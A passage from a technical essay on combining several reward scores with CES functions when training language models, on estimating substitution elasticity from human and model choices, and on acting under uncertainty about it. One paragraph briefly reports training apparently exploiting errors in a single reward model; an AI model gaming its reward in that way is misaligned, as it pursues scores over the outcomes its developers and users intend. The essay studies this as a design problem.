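| GDPO, soft minimum | 37.3% | 15.6% | 0.57 |
| The same, with rescaled scores | 47.0% | 25.0% | 0.59 |

Training on the plain average left the model worse than before with either algorithm. The success measures require every property to be acceptable, which favours rules that penalise the lowest score, but a chemist would probably judge a drug candidate the same way.

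Part of the geometric mean's advantage may come from how it handles scale rather than from substitution. The original properties have very different scales, which distort a plain average but don't affect how a geometric mean ranks answers. Gao and colleagues don't report results for a plain average of the rescaled scores, which would have separated the two effects. Scale is a weaker explanation for the GDPO result, because GDPO puts the scores on a common scale and the soft minimum still did far better than the average.

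*OneTrans-GSR*, which arranges lists of products, videos and advertisements in an online shop, found smaller differences. The table gives the gain over the shop's previous system, as predicted by the reward model:

| Training | Clicks | Orders | Sales value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 7.7% | 31.3% | 28.7% |
| GRPO | 7.5% | 26.1% | 20.6% |
| GDPO | 14.9% | 25.2% | 10.5% |

The geometric mean did best on orders and sales value, but GDPO raised clicks nearly twice as much. The paper doesn't treat the ranking as statistically established because the daily results varied too much. In a week-long test with real customers, the complete system raised sales per user by 2.63 per cent, but it replaced the old system entirely, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the geometric mean.

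*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) compared multiplying quality and diversity scores with standardising and then adding them. Multiplying did better on one benchmark and about the same on two others. The developers chose multiplication partly because it needs no weights.

### What low elasticities cost in training

A product gives a beginner little to learn from. Suppose a reward combines three independent pass/fail scores and the algorithm samples eight answers at a time. The model can learn only from groups in which the rewards differ:

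| Pass rate on each score | Groups with differences, sum | Groups with differences, product |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 66% |
| 90% | 92% | 92% |

At a pass rate of 10 per cent, an answer that passes two tests gets zero reward under the product, so the model gets no credit for partial progress. Once the model passes most tests, the two rules are equally informative. Gao and colleagues started from a model that already succeeded a third of the time, which may help explain why their geometric mean worked.

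A product might also have worked for Yuan and colleagues' mathematics problems, although they didn't test one. On the easiest benchmark, 86 per cent of untrained Qwen3-4B's answers were correct and 48 per cent used the correct format, so at least a third did both. On AIME the figures were 26 and 9 per cent, so perhaps none did both.

Checklist rewards with a veto, which fall to zero if an answer fails an essential item, have the same problem. If every answer in a group fails to mention a dangerous drug interaction, the model learns nothing from that group about the other items. A developer could first train the model on a sum of the item scores until it sometimes passes the essential item, then add the veto.

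Low elasticities also magnify errors in the lowest score. Suppose an answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.05 for safety, and either score could be wrong by 0.04 in either direction:

| Rule | Range if helpfulness is wrong | Range if safety is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.46 to 0.50 | 0.46 to 0.50 |
| Geometric mean | 0.21 to 0.22 | 0.09 to 0.28 |
| Minimum | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.09 |

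An algorithm that favours high-scoring answers will tend to pick those whose safety the reward model has overestimated. *OneTrans-GSR* averages three reward models for clicks, orders and sales value, and subtracts a small penalty when they disagree. A single reward model gave a larger predicted gain in sales value than this method (33.7 against 28.7 per cent), but a smaller actual gain in sales per user (1.41 against 2.63 per cent). This fits the idea that training exploited errors in the single model, though the two measures aren't strictly comparable.

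Standardising scores within a group can make noise look like a serious weakness. In an example by He and colleagues, one reward has nearly reached its maximum and varies by only 0.05, but standardising turns this into differences of 1.41. Suppose one answer is much better than the others on a second reward, with a standardised score of 1.73, but scores −1.41 on the reward that is near its maximum. Another answer scores −0.58 and 1.41. The soft minimum that Gao and colleagues used gives the first answer −1.45 and the second −0.71, so the worse answer ranks higher because of a meaningless difference. A plain sum also ranks the worse answer higher, but by a smaller margin.

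*OneTrans-GSR* uses a floor of 0.0001 to avoid zero rewards. An option that is worst on one score and best on the rest then gets a reward of 0.1 if there are four equally weighted scores, or 0.01 if there are two. A floor of 0.01 would raise these rewards to 0.32 and 0.1. The floor therefore determines how much success on the other scores can make up for a complete failure on one, and a designer should choose it as deliberately as σ.

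### Has anyone varied σ?

No published experiment seems to have trained the same model at several values of σ while keeping everything else the same. Gao and colleagues compared σ = 1 with an infinite σ, and their soft minimum isn't a CES function. Maura-Rivero and colleagues tried curvatures of 0 and 1, mostly on a single term of the sum, and got the erratic results described above. *One Ring to Rule Them All* (2026) is mathematically close because it uses a power mean, which is a CES function with equal weights. But it uses the power mean to average the changes in the probability of each token in an answer, not to combine different rewards.

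A useful experiment would need graded scores. With pass/fail scores, every CES function with σ at 1 or below gives 1 to an answer that passes everything and 0 to all others, so σ = 0.9 and σ = 0.1 are the same reward. It would also need several runs at each value of σ, since a constant that should have made no difference produced a 75 per cent win rate. The researchers could then make one aim harder to achieve partway through training and measure how far the model shifts its effort to the others. This would be like a price change in a demand study, and would show what elasticity the model had actually learned.

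## Learning the elasticity from choices

A designer who doesn't want to assume a value of σ can try to estimate it from people's choices. Some choices are far more useful for this than others, and the data developers collect to train chatbots mostly record the less useful ones.

### Why balanced comparisons don't settle σ

Suppose people value two goods equally and choose between pairs of options. In both rows of the table, option B has 4 more units of good 1 than option A and 2 fewer units of good 2. The last two columns give the utility of B minus the utility of A.

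| Choice | Option A | Option B | B's advantage at σ = 0.5 | B's advantage at σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 50 and 50 | 54 and 48 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Near a corner | 90 and 10 | 94 and 8 | −3.25 | 0.36 |

In the balanced choice, both kinds of people prefer B by nearly the same margin. Near the corner they disagree.

Real answers also contain errors. If they follow the Bradley–Terry model, with one unit of utility counting as one point, B wins the balanced choice 69 per cent of the time at σ = 0.5 and 73 per cent at σ = 5. Telling those rates apart reliably would take about 1,500 answers. Near the corner the rates are 4 and 59 per cent, so a handful of answers would be enough.

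For two equally weighted goods in similar amounts, with average m and difference d, utility is approximately

U ≈ m − d²/(8σm)

The elasticity appears only in the second term, which is tiny when d is small. For 54 and 48 units, this term is 0.18 at σ = 0.5 and 0.02 at σ = 5. A small error in the weights can hide that difference. Someone with σ = 5 and a weight of 0.47 on good 1 would answer the balanced question the same way as someone with σ = 0.5 and a weight of 0.5.

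Annotators usually compare two answers from the same chatbot to the same request. If the chatbot is already fairly helpful and fairly safe, very few pairs include an answer that is excellent in one respect and terrible in the other. A million such comparisons could therefore determine the weights precisely but leave σ almost undetermined. Reward scores also have no true zero, which is a separate problem. A developer who wants to learn σ has to write lopsided answers deliberately and ask people to judge them.

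The choice of utility function can also make strongly curved preferences look like random choice. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) cites a result about attitudes to risk showing that, with some standard utility functions, the difference in utility between two options shrinks towards zero as the curvature increases. A sum of power utilities can have the same problem, so it is safer to fit the CES function U, which stays in the units of the goods.

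### What two budgets can show

Choices from a budget are much more informative, because people can shift as much of their spending to one good as they like. With 100 to spend and prices of 1 and 2, a buyer with σ = 0.5 buys 41.4 units of good 1 and 29.3 of good 2, while a buyer with σ = 5 buys 94.1 and 2.9.

If the weights are also unknown, a second budget lets us find both σ and the ratio of the weights. Suppose someone buys 60 units of good 1 and 40 of good 2 when both prices are 1, and 75 and 12.5 units when the price of good 2 is 2. The ratio of good 1 to good 2 quadruples from 1.5 to 6 when the relative price doubles, so σ is ln 4/ln 2, or 2. From the first budget, the ratio of the weights is then 1.5^(1/2), or 1.22.

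*Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences* (Balcan, Daniely et al., 2014) shows that the number of budgets needed to learn a CES function in this way doesn't grow with the number of goods. Linear preferences take more budgets, and the number grows with both the number of goods and the precision required. A linear buyer who spends everything on good 1 shows that it is the best value for money, but not by how much.

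These results assume that the learner picks the prices and the buyer never makes a mistake. When the learner can't choose the data, Balcan and colleagues' result for CES functions assumes that ρ is known. Researchers studying real people offer them many budgets and fit a line to their choices, as in market demand estimation, but the researchers can vary prices far more than a shop would.

### Experiments on sharing money

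The best-known experiments of this kind are about generosity. In Andreoni and Miller's *Giving According to GARP* (2002), 176 students divided tokens between themselves and an anonymous partner, eight or eleven times each. A token might be worth three points to the student and one to the partner, or the reverse, and each point was worth 10 cents. The two goods are money for oneself and money for someone else.

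| What participants did | Share of participants | σ |
|---|---|---|
| Kept everything | 23% | Not applicable |
| Always equalised the two payments | 14% | 0 |
| Gave each token to whoever it was worth more to | 6% | Infinite |
| Came closest to keeping everything | 24% | 2.6 |
| Came closest to equalising | 16% | 0.74 |
| Came closest to maximising the total | 16% | 3.0 |

An average σ would describe hardly any of these people. In an extra task, 34 students could reduce both payments, and 8 of them did so, mostly when the partner would have received far more. No CES function with positive weights can reproduce that choice.

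Eight or eleven choices are too few to estimate σ well for one person, so Andreoni and Miller pooled similar participants. Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (*Individual Preferences for Giving*, 2005) gave each of 76 students 50 budgets, drawn at random and shown as graphs on a screen. They fitted a separate CES function to each of 45 students, after excluding those who kept nearly everything or chose too inconsistently. About half had a σ between 1.1 and 10, 14 had a σ clearly below 1 but well above zero, and the rest were close to Cobb-Douglas, Leontief or perfect substitutes. The 2007 published version adds budgets for three people, to separate generosity from views about how two other people should share.

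These figures show that σ varies greatly between people even in a simple task, and that 50 choices are enough to estimate it for most people who care about both goods. However, none of the figures can go into a reward function for food and housing.

### Are the choices consistent?

Fitting σ makes sense only if the choices reflect a stable preference. Suppose someone with 100 to spend buys 20 units of good 1 and 40 of good 2 when the prices are 1 and 2. When the prices are 2 and 1, the same person buys 40 and 20. Each time, the other combination would have cost only 80. The first choice implies that this person prefers 20 and 40 to 40 and 20, and the second implies the opposite.

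The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions, including longer chains of them. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a set of choices satisfies GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function fits them all. He also proposed an index of how close choices come to satisfying it. If we multiply every budget by the same fraction when working out what else the person could have afforded, the index is the largest fraction that leaves no contradictions. In the example, it is 0.8.

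Only 18 of Andreoni and Miller's 176 participants broke any of the consistency rules tested, and 3 scored below 0.95. But a test with few budgets is easy to pass. Fisman and colleagues calculated that random choices score 0.91 on average with eight budgets and 0.60 with fifty. In their own experiment, only 8 of the 76 students had no violations, and all 8 kept everything for themselves. Still, 54 of the 76 scored above 0.90. *GARP-EFM* (2026) similarly reports that 20 of 154 people in another dataset satisfied the axiom exactly over 50 budgets. People's choices seem consistent enough for a rough estimate of σ but not a precise one.

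### Recovering preferences from observed behaviour

An AI assistant would often have to learn by watching people act, without setting any prices. Inverse optimisation does this by searching for the utility function that would make the observed choices optimal. Chen and Kılınç-Karzan (2021), in *Online Convex Optimization Perspective for Learning from Dynamically Revealed Preferences*, give a method that updates its estimate after every choice. For a CES buyer with ρ between 0 and 1, one version of the update is

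new weight ∝ old weight × e^(η(bought^ρ − predicted^ρ))

where η sets the size of the step. If the buyer took more of a good than the current weights predict, its weight goes up.

The method recovers the weights but takes ρ as given, and a wrong ρ can go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose a Cobb-Douglas buyer with equal weights buys 50 and 25 units at prices of 1 and 2, and the learner assumes σ = 2. Weights of 0.41 and 0.59 then fit this purchase exactly. If the price of good 2 rises to 4, the learner predicts purchases of 66.7 and 8.3 units, but the buyer takes 50 and 12.5. A learner could run the method with several values of ρ and keep the one that predicts best, but this works only if prices move enough. Chen and Kılınç-Karzan tested their method on simulated buyers of 50 goods. In their CES test, ρ was 2, which suits someone minimising costs rather than someone who likes a mixture of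 goods.

Very low elasticities are hard to learn from for a different reason. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) tried to recover buyers' budgets from market prices and purchases. It succeeded in all markets with linear or Cobb-Douglas buyers but in hardly any with Leontief buyers, partly because a Leontief market can have several equilibria.

A learner can also choose its questions. In a test problem that several papers share, a person sees two baskets of three goods and marks on a slider how strongly they prefer one. An algorithm then picks the next pair to make the answer as informative as possible about ρ and the weights. *Performance Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Sequential Experimental Design* (2025) allows ten such questions. *Step-DAD* (2025) assumes at the start that ρ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and *Constrained Bayesian Experimental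 Design via Online Planning* (2026) also restricts ρ to that range. This rules out any σ below 1 before the first question, so the algorithm can never learn that a good is essential.

### Language models as choosers

Budget tasks also work on language models. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo divide 100 points between meat and tomatoes at 25 different sets of prices, and repeated this 100 times. The model scored 0.999 on Afriat's index and had a σ of 2.0, compared with 0.963 and 1.6 for a sample of Americans.

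The model's consistency depended on how the question was asked. When the researchers stated the same prices as points per unit instead of units per point, its score for food fell to 0.894. When they listed 11 options to choose from, it fell to 0.780. People's choices also became less consistent, but the drop was smaller. The researchers did not estimate σ in these conditions because the choices no longer fitted any stable preference well, so the estimate of 2.0 comes from only one way of asking the question.

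Later models do better. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the risk and sharing tasks but not the food task. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 0.994 and 1.000, and listing the options lowered scores only for the study's two small models.

In June 2026, Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models that answer without reasoning first, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, on choices between investments. Every model preferred higher returns with less risk, and the models rarely preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. But adding a third investment that was worse than both others often changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. When both options were identical, many models nearly always picked the same label. Models' answers are therefore most sensitive to the order of the options in balanced comparisons, which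 already contain little information about σ.

Other studies measure exchange rates between goods. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models about outcomes such as a number of lives saved in one country, and found that GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. It fitted a separate logarithmic curve to each good. Adding up these curves would give σ = 1, but that value would only reflect the choice of curve, because the study did not offer mixtures of goods. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) asked six models how much money would justify accepting discomfort for the user. For moderate pain, four models began to accept at €1 to €5, GPT-4o wanted almost €150, and Mixtral always refused. Estimating σ from such prices would require repeating the questions for richer and poorer users.

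A model's answers may also differ from what it does as an agent. In *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.4 had a budget for looking things up, and some questions required research that used about 322 units. The model did this research in none of the cases when its budget was 202 units, and in only 2.6 per cent when its budget was 644. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends treating consistency tests as diagnostics, not as proof that a model has a stable utility function.

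No published study seems to have estimated σ between two human goods for a model released in 2026. Training a model to have a particular σ may be easier than finding the one it already has. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned a small Llama model by converting the utility differences they wanted into odds of choosing each option, and its choices closely matched their target attitudes to risk. The same procedure should work for a CES function. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) suggests penalising a model in training by one minus its score on Afriat's index, but that would not protect essential goods, because a linear agent that spends everything on the cheaper good gets a perfect score.

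### Acting before σ is known

If people have answered only balanced questions, an agent's beliefs about σ will stay close to whatever its designer assumed at the start. The agent then needs a rule for acting while σ is uncertain. Take the usual budget of 100, with prices of 1 and 2 and equal weights, and suppose σ could be 0.5 or infinite:

| Rule | Good 1 | Good 2 | Utility if σ = 0.5 | Utility if σ is infinite |
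|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average U, both equally likely | 51.2 | 24.4 | 33.1 | 37.8 |
| Highest average U, infinite σ 80% likely | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Highest average ln U, infinite σ 80% likely | 69.0 | 15.5 | 25.3 | 42.2 |
| Best worst case | 41.4 | 29.3 | 34.3 | 35.4 |
| Smallest worst percentage loss | 63.9 | 18.0 | 28.1 | 41.0 |

Averaging works well when both values are equally likely. But if the agent is 80 per cent sure that the goods are perfect substitutes, it gives up good 2 and accepts a one-in-five chance of leaving people with nothing. Averaging ln U prevents this, because ln U falls to minus infinity when people lose an essential good. The drawback is that if the agent must choose between whole plans, even a one-in-a-million chance that a good is essential rules out every plan without it.

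The worst-case rule needs no probabilities. For any combination of goods, CES utility with fixed weights that add up to one is never higher at a lower σ, so the rule amounts to acting on the lowest σ the designer considers possible. If that is zero, the agent follows the minimum rule, which causes large losses when one good is far more expensive than the other. The rule in the last row of the table is less extreme. It compares each outcome with the best people could have had at that σ, and guarantees them 82 per cent of it either way.

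If people can answer, asking them works better than any of these rules. Before spending the budget, the agent could ask whether they would rather have 100 units of good 1 alone or 33 units of each good. People with linear preferences would choose the first, and people with σ = 0.5 would choose the second. If both kinds of preferences are equally likely, knowing the answer raises average utility from 35.4 to 42.2, so the agent could spend up to 16 per cent of the budget to find out and still do no worse. The answer would be almost useless to an agent that could only move a few units away from 50 of each, because the best small changes are nearly the same for both values of σ.

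An agent could therefore act without asking when its options rank the same under every plausible value of σ, and ask people when the ranking varies. People may misjudge what it would be like to go without something they have always had, so even a clear answer is a weak reason to take an irreversible step. The agent should also compare each plan with what people had at the start. Otherwise it could reach a corner through many small steps without ever having to ask.
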